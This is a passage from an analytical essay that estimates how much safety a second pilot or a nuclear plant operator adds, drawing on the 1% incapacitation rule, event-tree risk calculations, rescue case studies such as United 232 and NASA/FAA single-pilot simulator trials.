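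These rates give a first estimate of the second pilot's value. If every collapse of a lone pilot destroyed an airliner with 150 people on board, each loss would be the $2.13 billion calculated earlier, and at the US rate a second pilot would be worth about **$480 an hour** for this duty alone. Automation that could land the aircraft without a pilot would reduce that value. If the post costs $150 an hour, as in the earlier example, it stops paying for itself on this ground once automation saves about 70% of the flights on which a lone pilot collapses. But to pass the equivalence test, automation would have to do as well as the second pilot, which under the rule means saving 99.9% of those flights.

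Two of the 50 US cases led to accidents, so DeJohn and colleagues put the chance of an accident after an in-flight medical event at 4%. The rule's figure of 1 in 1,000 is 40 times lower, but it covers only fatal accidents after a complete collapse, so comparing the two is misleading. Nobody died in the two accidents, and both followed impairments rather than collapses. None of the 39 full incapacitations caused an accident, although 39 cases are only enough to show that the chance is below about 7%.

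The two accidents reveal a gap in the rule. In one, a captain misjudged the aircraft's height on a rainy approach over water and hit the approach lights. The captain was wearing contact lenses that focused one eye for distance and the other for reading. In the other, a captain who had been awake for 40 of the previous 66 hours stalled a cargo plane on approach, with a first officer who had been awake for 47 of them. Neither captain collapsed, so neither first officer took over. On the cargo plane, fatigue had impaired both pilots, and the rule has no term for that kind of shared failure.

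Medical events put five other flights in serious danger, and another pilot recovered the aircraft each time. In two of the five, though, the first officer fell ill and the captain recovered the aircraft. One first officer had a seizure during an approach, pushed the rudder pedal all the way down and slumped over the controls. The aircraft had descended to 1,000 feet by the time flight attendants pulled him off. A captain flying alone would not have faced that emergency. A crew of two has twice as many people who can fall ill, so counting all five flights as rescues by the second pilot would overstate how much safety a second pilot adds.

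*Pilot Incapacitation*, a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, lists 98 cases of incapacitation between 1975 and March 2006. Most occurred in airline operations, but all ten fatal accidents happened in single-pilot operations. This supports the idea that a second pilot matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how large the effect is on an airliner, because private pilots often fly simpler aircraft under looser medical standards, and a pilot who recovers while flying alone may never report the incident.

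### Is the rule too strict?

Many critics of the 1% rule, which limits a pilot's yearly risk of medical incapacitation, have thought it too strict. Flights are longer than they were in the early 1980s, so a smaller share of flight time is critical. When Greenhaw and Tvaryanas assumed two-hour flights with 3% of the time critical, the calculated rate fell from 1 to 0.35 fatal accidents per billion hours. *USAFSAM Aeromedical Consultation Service Medical Risk Assessment and Airworthiness Matrix* (Mayes, Keirns and colleagues, 2023) recounts a complaint that regulators accept an engine failure risk of about 5.8% a year in twin-engine aircraft but hold pilots to 1%.

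Mayes and the other US Air Force doctors also wanted to judge illnesses that impair a pilot without disabling them, so they built a table that grades both the likelihood and the severity of a medical event. Decisions based on the table matched the earlier ones in 88 of 99 past cases and were more permissive in eight.

The rule could also be too lenient, because of what it assumes about the rest of the flight. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas write the full calculation as

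**accidents per hour = N × A₁ × P + N × A₂ × (1 − P)**

N is the number of incapacitations per hour, and P is the share of the flight spent in the critical period, takeoff and landing. A₁ is the chance that an incapacitation in the critical period causes an accident, and A₂ is the chance in the rest of the flight. The rule sets A₂ to zero, which they list among its weakest assumptions. With their updated figures, an A₂ of 1 in 1,000 would add 1.1 accidents per billion hours and more than quadruple the total. Nearly all of the flight lies outside the critical period, so even a tiny A₂ can add more risk than takeoff and landing do.

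### When one pilot is alone

A₂ matters most for extended minimum-crew operations, because they leave one pilot alone outside the critical period. The ICAO chapter states that the 1% rule cannot apply to a pilot who flies the public alone, because the calculation depends on a colleague being there to take over.

Evans and Radcliffe suggest that a limit of 0.5% a year might be reasonable for single-pilot commercial flights. They point out that the actual rate of 0.25% has coincided with an acceptable safety record. But airlines achieved that record with two pilots on board.

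When one pilot is incapacitated while the other is asleep, something has to detect the incapacitation, wake the sleeping pilot and keep the aircraft safe until that pilot is ready. If incapacitations happen once in a million hours, this process must fail no more than once in 1,000 times to keep accidents within one per billion hours. Confirming that would take about 3,000 simulated incapacitations without a loss, nearly four times the 800 used for the original rule.

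A pilot's incapacitation is hard to detect, even for a colleague in the next seat. Airlines teach pilots to suspect a problem when a colleague twice fails to respond properly to them. The 90-second average for noticing a colleague's incapacitation comes from the 1971 study, where times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier report from the EASA project that later found equivalence unproven. It looked for instruments that could replace the colleague and found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation.

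Each sensor has a weakness. Talking or moving can disturb chest electrodes, sunglasses can interfere with eye trackers, and electromagnetic fields can distort measurements of brain activity. Designers also have to choose between false alarms and late ones. Rutten and colleagues warn that a system set to avoid false alarms might need several minutes to establish that a pilot is asleep or dead.

False alarms are a serious problem because incapacitation is so rare. At the rates in the table, a lone pilot would collapse about once in four million hours. A monitor that raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours would wake the resting pilot about 4,000 times for every real collapse, and crews might well learn to distrust it.

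Another approach is to watch what the pilot does. A Boeing system displays a warning when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time. Airbus tried a similar device on 28 flights, and the researchers concluded that pilot inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably. Trains have long used pedals or switches that the driver must keep operating, but a collapsed driver can still hold a pedal down, as happened before the 2003 crash at Waterfall in Australia.

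Detection also has to be fast. After a rapid loss of pressure above 35,000 feet, a person has only about 15 seconds of useful consciousness, and the resting pilot may need several minutes to wake up and reach the controls. Some aircraft can descend automatically in this situation. Garmin sells a system for smaller aircraft that can divert to an airport and land if the pilot stops responding. These systems help only with the kinds of incapacitation they can detect.

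Many of the problems pilots report develop gradually. Rutten and colleagues received usable descriptions of incapacitation or impairment from 4,161 European pilots, and 39% of them mentioned fatigue. The 1% rule treats incapacitation as equally likely throughout the flight, but a pilot alone on a quiet night is more likely to doze off than one talking to a colleague. Removing the colleague could therefore make incapacitation more frequent as well as more dangerous.

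*Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) concludes that regulators need a new way to assess medical risk before they allow such flights. It also notes that EASA's current limitations would exclude pilots over 60 from these operations.

### Event trees in nuclear plants

The 1% rule is a small example of an event tree, a diagram that nuclear engineers use to estimate the risk of a whole plant. The tree starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system or a person could succeed or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its frequency. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage gives the total risk.

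For each crew action, analysts estimate a human error probability, the chance that the crew does the wrong thing or acts too late. They consider how much time the crew has, how clear the instruments are, and how often the crew has practised the task.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An initiating event happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century. An automatic system fails to handle it 1 time in 1,000, and an operator then fails to correct the problem 5% of the time.

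| What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic system works | 0.01 × 0.999 | 0.00999 |
| The automatic system fails and the operator succeeds | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.95 | 9.5 in a million |
| Both fail and the plant suffers damage | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.5 in a million |

All other accidents together add a risk of 5 in a million a year, so the total is 5.5 in a million. Without the operator, every failure of the automatic system would cause damage. The risk from such failures would rise from 0.5 to 10 in a million, and the total would rise to 15.

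Engineers call the ratio between these totals the risk achievement worth of the operator's action. It is the factor by which total risk would rise if the action always failed:

15 / 5.5 ≈ **2.7**

An operator who never made a mistake would lower the total from 5.5 to 5 in a million, or by 9%. Better training would therefore achieve little in this plant, but removing the operator would nearly triple the risk.

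The ratio is useful for deciding which actions in one plant deserve the most attention, but it is a poor measure of what a post is worth. If other accidents added 100 in a million to the yearly risk instead of 5, the operator would still prevent 9.5 in a million, but the risk achievement worth would drop to about 1.1. The value formula therefore uses the difference between the totals. If damage to the plant cost $10 billion, preventing 9.5 in a million a year would be worth $95,000 a year. Keeping one person on duty day and night would probably cost several times that, so the post would need other duties to justify it.

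A second operator would add much less than the first. People in the same control room see the same displays and can talk each other into the same wrong diagnosis. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human reliability gives a formula for highly dependent actions, in which the second person's chance of failing rises from p to (1 + p)/2 once the first has failed. If p is 5% for each operator, the second fails 52.5% of the time when the first has failed. Both then fail 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. With this dependence, the second operator prevents about 0.24 accidents in a million years, a fortieth of what the first prevents.

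### How good are the human error estimates?

Engineers can test valves and pumps thousands of times, but they have far fewer chances to watch a crew handle a serious accident. The International HRA Empirical Study (HRA stands for human reliability analysis) compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 crews in a control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. In one scenario, the crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. Nearly all did so in time when the symptoms were clear, but only about half did when a broken steam line hid some of the symptoms.

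The analysts were better at explaining what would make a task difficult than at estimating the probability of error. Their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. A later study at a US plant's simulator found large differences even between teams of analysts that used the same method, so choosing a standard method wouldn't solve the problem.

Fourteen crews are also too few to show which number is right. If crews fail at a task 5% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that all 14 will succeed, and 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

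The value of a sole operator is not very sensitive to this error. In the example, an operator who fails 0.5% of the time prevents 9.95 accidents in a million years, and one who fails 50% of the time prevents 5, so a hundredfold increase in the estimated failure rate only about halves the operator's value. However, the remaining risk on that path rises a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 5 accidents in a million years. The estimates may therefore be good enough to show that an operator is worth having but far too rough to show that the plant is safe.

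The failure rate of the automation matters more for the operator's value. If the automatic system failed 1 time in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the operator would prevent a tenth as many accidents. Engineers can check a rate of 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 failure-free tests, provided the tests resemble real emergencies. The human error probability has to be measured in the emergencies that the automation fails to handle, because in the Halden results a fairly easy task became one that operators failed about half the time when the instruments were misleading.

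### How many operators US nuclear rules require

The older US rules require a single operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised an alternative set of rules for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The new rules are optional and leave the older ones in place, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains.

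The new rules tie staffing to what people have to do in an accident. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes a special category for plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. These plants can use operators who work under a general licence instead of individual ones. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that smaller crews and remote operation are also possibilities under the rules. A company still has to analyse the risks, using either probabilistic methods such as event trees or another systematic approach, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

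The NRC has also proposed a broader overhaul that would make more use of risk analysis and apply to existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

If a safety analysis gives operators no credit for controlling accidents, removing the operators can't change the calculated risk, so their risk achievement worth is exactly 1. This is a sensible reason to require fewer people for the accidents in the analysis, but it doesn't show that they would be useless in an accident nobody thought to include.

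## How many accidents do people prevent, and how many do they cause?

A nuclear risk analysis covers only the accidents that somebody thought of. We could instead count the accidents people have prevented in their jobs and subtract the ones they caused, but only the second count has good records. Investigators spend months establishing who did what after an airliner crashes, while usually nobody writes anything down when a pilot notices a fault, deals with it and lands safely.

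Airline safety investigators study crashes and mostly ignore the flights that land safely. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, by the NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), compares this to the reverse problem in the Second World War, when military planners looked at the aircraft that returned and wanted to add armour where those aircraft had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes, because the aircraft hit there had not come back.

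The reporting systems make the gap worse. A US system for confidential safety reports receives nearly 2,000 a week and sorts them into 14 kinds of anomaly and 17 kinds of primary problem, but has only four categories for what an air traffic controller did in response. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 12 controllers who had all filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what people did well. The controllers said adapting to trouble was "what they get paid to do."

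### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, tried to estimate how many accidents people prevent. Jets worldwide made 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. Studies implicate human error in 70% to 80% of accidents. Holbrook used 80%, which gives about 310 accidents involving human error. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, according to PARC/CAST (2013), a joint government and industry working group on cockpit systems.

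| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error played a part | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

48,799,922 / 310 ≈ **157,000**

Pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error, according to a NASA team's "thought exercise" in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the Air Line Pilots Association's magazine.

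The calculation's weak step is counting every malfunction that pilots managed as an averted accident, whether it was a faulty indicator or an engine fire. Many of these malfunctions would have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them. We need the share that would otherwise have ended in an accident, but nobody has measured it.

| Share of malfunctions that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented | Accidents involving human error | Difference |
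|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 | +4,570 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 310 | +178 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 310 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 49 | 310 | −261 |

If 1 in 10,000 malfunctions would have ended in an accident without pilots, pilots prevent about 16 accidents for each one they help to cause. If the share is 1 in a million, they help to cause about six for each one they prevent. The 157,000 is therefore best read as a break-even point. On this account, pilots stop being a net benefit when the share falls below 1 in 157,000.

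Some of the other inputs understate how much pilots add to safety. The count of malfunctions managed leaves out the times pilots avoid storms, catch controllers' mistakes or turn back from bad approaches. The count of accidents involving human error may also include some that would have happened anyway. If half of the 310 would have happened with no pilot on board, because the automation replacing the pilot would have failed too, the break-even share falls to about 1 in 315,000.

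The table also has no category for accidents that a crew made less severe. If half the passengers survive a crash because of what the pilots did, it still counts as a crash. If a mechanic's mistake started it, an analyst might even count it as an accident that people caused.

The comparison so far is between having pilots and having none. A second pilot's value depends on how often malfunctions occur that a lone pilot would fail to handle, and the break-even rate for these is much lower. At $100 an hour, the earlier break-even rate for a second pilot was one emergency beyond a lone pilot every 10 to 11 million hours. If flights last two hours, a malfunction comes up about once every ten hours, so that rate is about one malfunction in a million. A second pilot who caused few accidents could therefore be worth paying for even if the share of malfunctions that required one was so low that the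 same share would make pilots as a whole look harmful.

### Fourteen rescues

Researchers can look for flights where the crew clearly made a difference instead of counting malfunctions. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a University of Michigan study for the Federal Aviation Administration, analyses 14 airline accidents and serious failures between 1988 and 2018 that ended better than one might have expected.

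They found the cases mainly in the agency's database of lessons learned and among winners of airmanship awards from the pilots' union. They looked for events after 1990 but added a few older ones that were especially good illustrations. They left out some recent events that lacked an official account.

Some of the crews changed a standard procedure to suit the damage. On Qantas flight 32, where an engine had burst and fuel was leaking from the left wing, the pilots refused to follow on-screen instructions to pump fuel into that wing. Other crews had to improvise. After ice destroyed both engines of a Scandinavian Airlines jet in 1991, the captain flew it through treetops to slow its descent before it hit the ground, and everybody survived.

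Second pilots helped in several of the rescues. On TACA flight 110, which lost both engines in a storm, the captain was lining up to ditch in a canal when the first officer saw a grass levee beside it. They landed there, and only one person was hurt. But in half of the 14 cases, the two pilots also had help from others who happened to be on board. Qantas flight 32 had five pilots in the cockpit, and they still needed 50 minutes to work through the procedures. Sarter and colleagues conclude that a second pilot seems necessary but may not be enough.

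That conclusion is stronger than the 14 cases can support. All of these aircraft had at least two pilots, so we can't compare them with aircraft flown by one. We also can't tell how much the extra pilots mattered without knowing how often extra pilots are on board and how often crews lost an aircraft despite having them.

The study also deliberately left out the crews' mistakes, some of them serious, because its subject was what they did well. Investigators found that the crew of American Airlines flight 1400 had prolonged an engine fire by interrupting an emergency checklist for nonessential tasks. The pilots of Air Transat flight 236 responded to a fuel imbalance by pumping fuel towards the leak, and lost that fuel. They later glided 75 miles without engine power to a runway. That was remarkable flying, but a fair account of the crew's value would include both the mistake and the landing.

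A sample selected for rescues can show that rescues happen and which kinds of failure require them. Sarter and colleagues identify hidden defects that surface in flight, failures that engineers had dismissed as practically impossible, and floods of alarms from a single fault. Designers can use this list to decide what automation would have to handle before it replaced anyone. But we can't estimate the probability of a rescue from this sample, because the 14 successes could have come from 15 attempts or 1,400.

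Six of the 14 events happened between 2007 and 2016, the decade used for the 157,000 figure, so pilots prevented at least six accidents in that decade. They would have to have prevented 310 to break even. The true number is certainly higher than six, since the researchers never tried to find every case, but nobody knows whether it reaches 310.

### Similar failures, different endings

Comparing successes with failures is more informative. Sarter and colleagues compared three of their cases with two fatal crashes in which the aircraft had also lost the use of both engines.

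| Flight | Height when power failed | People in the cockpit | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 feet | 3 | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 2 | 0 of 306 |
| Scandinavian 751 | about 3,000 feet | 3 | 0 of 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 2 | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 | about 1,500 feet | 3 | 43 of 58 |

The researchers attribute much of the difference in outcomes to calm crews and good communication, inside the cockpit and with air traffic control. This is plausible, but with only five flights, many other explanations are possible. All three successes were jets, and both crashes were the same type of propeller aircraft. The TransAsia crew had the least height in which to respond. The Tuninter pilots were rated as communicating well with each other, and their difficulty was with a controller who struggled to understand English. The researchers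 also knew how each flight had ended when they rated it. The number of people in the cockpit doesn't distinguish the successes from the crashes.

### What would have happened to United 232?

United Airlines flight 232 is probably the best-known rescue in the study. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over the American Midwest, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew found they could steer a little by giving one wing engine more thrust than the other. They reached the runway at Sioux City, where a wing dropped in the last 100 feet and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

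The aircraft was rolling to the right, and the captain stopped the roll by cutting power on the left engine. An autopilot that worked through the hydraulics could not have done this, so with nobody at the controls, everyone would almost certainly have died. It is therefore reasonable to credit the people in the cockpit with saving 185 lives, or about $2.6 billion at the US value of a statistical life. That estimate would change if an autopilot could steer with the engines alone.

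It is harder to judge what would have happened with just one person fewer. Denny Fitch, a pilot travelling as a passenger, joined the captain, first officer and flight engineer in the cockpit. He had read about a Japanese airliner that lost its hydraulics in 1985, and he had practised flying with only the throttles in a simulator. He worked the throttles while the others handled everything else. The captain, Alfred Haynes, later said they would not have reached Sioux City without everyone working together.

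If Haynes was right that all four were essential, 185 more people would have died if any one of them had been missing. But counting those 185 lives once for each of the four gives 740, and the aircraft carried only 296 people. Analysts who credit each crew member with the whole rescue therefore overstate the crew's value. To value a second pilot, they have to compare two specific crews, and no airliner today would have the 1989 crew of three plus Fitch.

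Luck also affected how many people survived. After the accident, other DC-10 pilots tried the same approach in a simulator and could not control the aircraft's pitching with any precision. The investigators concluded that crews could not be trained to fly such an approach and that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully. On another attempt, the same four people might have saved everyone or no one. The weather was clear and the land was flat. The local emergency services were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available, and 285 members of the National Guard were on duty nearby. The right measure of the crew's value is the average number of survivors over many attempts, but there was only one attempt.

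### The harm people do

Most of the harm people cause comes from ordinary mistakes. A second pilot can catch a colleague's mistakes, but can also distract the colleague or assume the colleague has already checked something. According to Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff* (2008), mishaps from pilot error fell from 14.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–1987 to 8.5 in 1998–2002, and those involving poor crew interaction fell from 2.8 to 0.9.

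That 0.9 overstates the harm done by the second pilot, who caused an accident only if the flight would have been safe without them. A lone pilot can't interact badly with a colleague, but many of these flights would not have been safe with one pilot either. If a first officer fails to speak up about a captain's error, the captain alone would have made the same error with nobody there to notice it.

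People can also intervene wrongly with equipment that is working. Shortly after TransAsia flight 235 took off in 2015, a faulty automatic system took the right engine out of use, and the crew then shut down the working left engine. Cross-checking is meant to prevent this mistake, but one pilot acted before the other had confirmed the problem. A second person lowers the risk of a wrong intervention only if the first waits for the check, and waiting can be dangerous, for example when an engine is on fire.

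People can also respond wrongly when automation disconnects. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, unreliable speed readings made the autopilot disconnect. A startled pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered it. Sarter and colleagues consider surprise a likely cause of the pilot's response. More people in the cockpit would help only if at least one of them stayed calm enough to see what was wrong.

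Deliberate harm is much rarer, but it is hard to leave out of the count. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 crashed an Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Statement on Germanwings Accident Report* (2016) quotes the French investigators' finding that this was a "deliberate and planned action" by the co-pilot, who was alone in the cockpit after the captain stepped out. *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the French investigation agency BEA, places the first knocks on the cockpit door about five and a half minutes before the impact. Violent blows followed, but the door had been strengthened to keep hijackers out, and the captain could not get back in to save the flight.

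A crew of two is twice as likely as a lone pilot to include somebody who means to crash the aircraft, so two pilots are safer against this risk only if the colleague's presence stops more than half of the attempts. It may well do so, since a pilot would have to wait to be alone, and some would never try with someone watching. Extended minimum-crew operations look worse on this point than either a lone pilot or two pilots together, because they keep two people who might do it and leave each of them alone for hours.

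In the United States, at least, deliberate crashes by pilots are too rare to cancel the value of a second pilot. A second pilot worth $100 an hour would have to add one deliberate crash the size of Germanwings every 21 million flight hours to cancel that value. Dale Wilson (2016), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that suicide caused under 0.3% of 2,758 fatal US civil aircraft accidents in ten years, and none of those suicides was on an airline flight. US airlines flew about 14 million hours a year in the 1990s. Ten years at that pace without a deliberate crash would put the rate below about one in 47 million hours, by the rule of three. The estimate is less certain for other countries, because BEA found that information on earlier events like Germanwings was limited and hard to obtain.

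### How the unions use the numbers

Pilots' unions are keen to cite the 157,000 figure. The British union BALPA describes it as the number of times pilots step in "to keep flights safe" for each pilot error that contributes to an accident. ALPA printed the figure in an article that also included an appeal for "Safety Starts with Two", its campaign against smaller crews. The union also publicised a letter from US senators who want the Federal Aviation Administration to oppose extended minimum-crew operations (ALPA, 2025). The Allied Pilots Association, another US union, argues that the two-pilot model has "successfully trapped many errors and prevented mishaps."

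The last claim is surely true, but "many" is too vague to show whether a second salary is justified. The 157,000 figure doesn't show this either, because it would be the same if one of the two pilots had done all the work. Unions also have an obvious interest in keeping the jobs, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

*Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) also cites the malfunctions on 20% of flights as evidence that crews routinely prevent incidents. Some of those malfunctions would have become incidents if crews hadn't intervened, but the 20% figure doesn't show how many.

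Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, counting the accidents that people cause and ignoring the ones they prevent. Holbrook and colleagues discuss a 2016 plan for flying taxis in which Uber did this. Uber observed that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. The share of accidents caused by human error is also a poor measure of how dangerous pilots are. We should expect that share to rise as aircraft become more reliable, even if pilots make no more mistakes, because fewer accidents will start with a broken part.

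A better sceptical reply is that the unions have to show how many accidents would have happened without the second pilot. The unions haven't done this, but no one has shown that the number is small either.

### What to write down

Holbrook and colleagues want airlines to learn from successful flights as well as from accidents. They recommend having trained observers in the cockpit record what goes right, adding questions about good decisions to incident reports, and combining these with flight recorder data. Combining them is currently difficult because a national safety database leaves out the flight times and airline names that analysts need to match records, in order to protect those who report.

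The researchers also tested a way to find rescues automatically. They trained a machine-learning program on recorder data from 1,000 flights. In half of them, the plane was flying too fast as it descended through 1,000 feet. The program learned which earlier conditions tended to lead to this. In some of the other flights, its estimate of the risk rose sharply and then fell after the pilot acted, for example by selecting a lower speed.

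This is a promising way to find the moments when pilots mattered, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them. The program learned from flights with pilots on board, so its estimate already includes the chance that a pilot will fix the problem. A plane going too fast at 1,000 feet is also unlikely to crash.

We can't work out how many accidents people prevent just by collecting more records of good behaviour. Ten of the 12 controllers said that they adapted to events at least once every session at their desk. Only about 12% of more than 10 million flights into US airports fully kept to the published height and route for their arrival. People adjust the plan all the time, and estimating the number of accidents prevented from a list of a million adjustments would be no easier than from a list of a million malfunctions.

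A usable record would cover every malfunction and mistake in a fixed sample of flights, including those that had no consequences. Experts would grade the seriousness of each event before learning how the flight ended. The record would show who noticed the problem, who acted, what the automation was doing, and who had made any mistake that a colleague caught. Researchers would then replay events in a simulator from the moment before anyone intervened, once with only the automation, once with one pilot and once with two.

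Grading malfunctions by seriousness first makes this test practical. To show that fewer than one malfunction in 157,000 would become an accident without pilots, researchers would have to replay about 470,000 random malfunctions and see no accidents. If experts rate one malfunction in 1,000 as serious, and the rest really are harmless, the break-even rate becomes one serious malfunction in 157, and about 470 replays of serious malfunctions without an accident would be enough. If a tenth of those replays ended in accidents, pilots would be preventing nearly 5,000 accidents a decade.

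Researchers can replay fewer malfunctions if experts first rule out the harmless ones. But the experts may dismiss one that could have been fatal, so researchers should also replay some of those ruled out. They should screen and replay pilots' mistakes in the same way, because an airline that replayed only malfunctions would learn how often a second pilot saves a flight but not how often one endangers it.

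## What do simulator trials show when one pilot is taken away?

In small simulator trials, researchers have compared how one pilot and two pilots handle the same malfunctions. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran one such trial and published the results in 2016 and 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, paired into 18 crews, repeatedly flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver towards Albuquerque over two days. Each crew made two normal flights and six with a failure.

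Each failure came up in 18 runs. In six, both pilots were in the cockpit throughout. In another six, the captain was resting when the failure happened, unable to see or hear what was going on, and came back about two minutes later. In the last six, one pilot flew alone until landing. The groups were small and made up of different people, so one unusually good or bad pilot could noticeably change a group's result.

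### A broken drive shaft

In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a failure at 36,000 feet, when the shaft driving the left generator broke. The researchers had also disabled the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that could have supplied electricity. Warning lights came on across the overhead panel, and the electrical system began switching off equipment to save power, with no message identifying what was off. Three checklists matched the lights. The important one was for disconnecting the broken drive, which could otherwise damage the generator further and perhaps start an engine fire.

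| | Two pilots | Captain resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Correct checklist at some point before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Put on oxygen masks after losing pressure | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Landed safely | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Two-pilot crews started with the correct checklist in 3 of 6 runs (50%), and the other crews did so in 2 of 12 (17%). With so few runs, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time even if crew size made no difference. A trial would need about 30 runs with each kind of crew to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 17%.

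The cabin pressure results are weaker still. The power-saving system kept interrupting the cooling of the units that pressurise the cabin, and pilots had to keep resetting those units. Half the lone pilots lost pressure, but so did a third of the two-pilot crews, a difference of one run. None of the three lone pilots who lost pressure put on a mask, although the rules require one above 10,000 feet. Neither did one of the pairs that lost pressure. Some pilots said they would have noticed sooner in a real aircraft because their ears would have popped.

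One pilot flying alone ran no checklist because flying, talking to controllers and dealing with the electrical faults took up all his attention. This happened only once, but it is useful because it shows how a lone pilot can run out of time, a problem designers could address.

### Losing the hydraulics, and losing both generators

A hydraulic leak produced a clearer difference. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, two-pilot crews opened the right checklist after 54 seconds on average. Lone pilots and crews with a resting captain took about three times as long. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. But most of the delay for crews with a resting captain came from a two-minute wait that the experimenters imposed. Without it, those crews were about as quick as the two-pilot crews. The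 lone pilots were slow because the leak disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while they looked for the checklist.

Two pilots flying alone lost track of what their aircraft were doing. One meant to hold altitude but selected the wrong autopilot mode and dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other worked through checklists for nearly ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with no autopilot engaged. That descent caused no harm because a controller had already cleared it and the aircraft was well trimmed. All 18 flights landed safely. Kramer and colleagues warn that the same lapse could quickly become catastrophic without a second pilot to notice it. Their warning is reasonable, but the trial doesn't show how often that would happen.

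A returning pilot can also make mistakes that a lone pilot wouldn't. In one run, the first officer didn't say how far he had got with the checklist, and the captain came back and started in the wrong place. They never switched off the hydraulic pumps, one of which could have burned out or caught fire.

The hardest test was the loss of both generators, which Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. The crews had a battery that would last at least 30 minutes and flight instruments on the left side only. With no autopilot, they had to fly by hand and land at night without landing lights.

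All 18 aircraft reached a runway, but two ran off the side before steering back and stopping. One was flown by a lone pilot who forgot the flaps and touched down at 200 knots instead of about 140. The other landed very hard, with a crew whose captain had been resting. None of the six crews that had two pilots throughout left the runway, but that could be chance. If two of the 18 runs were picked at random, neither would come from those six crews 43% of the time.

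The crews' choice of airport is harder to attribute to chance. Denver was the obvious choice, but it had thunderstorms and a cloud base of 500 feet, compared with 10,000 feet at Grand Junction. All six lone pilots went to Denver without looking for better weather nearby. Three of the six two-pilot crews found Grand Junction, and nobody else did. If crew type made no difference, all three would be two-pilot crews only about 2% of the time. But the researchers measured many other things, so finding one result this unlikely is less surprising than that figure suggests. In two early runs, controllers also failed to mention Grand Junction when they should have.

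A second pilot did not help crews maintain cabin pressure in this failure. Seventeen of the 18 crews lost it, and none of them understood how to restore it with the manual controls. The exception was a lone pilot. A colleague with the same gap in training is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake.

In all three failures, lone pilots rated their workload higher than pilots flying with a colleague did, though none of the differences was statistically significant by itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, lone pilots rated the drive-shaft failure 67, while the average ratings from pilots with a colleague were in the 40s. The ratings were 53 compared with 29 and 35 for the hydraulic leak, and 74 compared with about 65 for the generator failure. Lone pilots also rated each failure as less safe.

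### What 18 flights without a crash can show

Neither the lone pilots, who flew 18 runs across these three failures, nor the two-pilot crews ever crashed. Because lone pilots never crashed, the trial can't show how often a second pilot would prevent a crash. It measures how much better two pilots cope than one.

Eighteen runs are also too few to show that lone pilots would rarely crash. If the three failures are equally dangerous, the crash rate could be as high as 15%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

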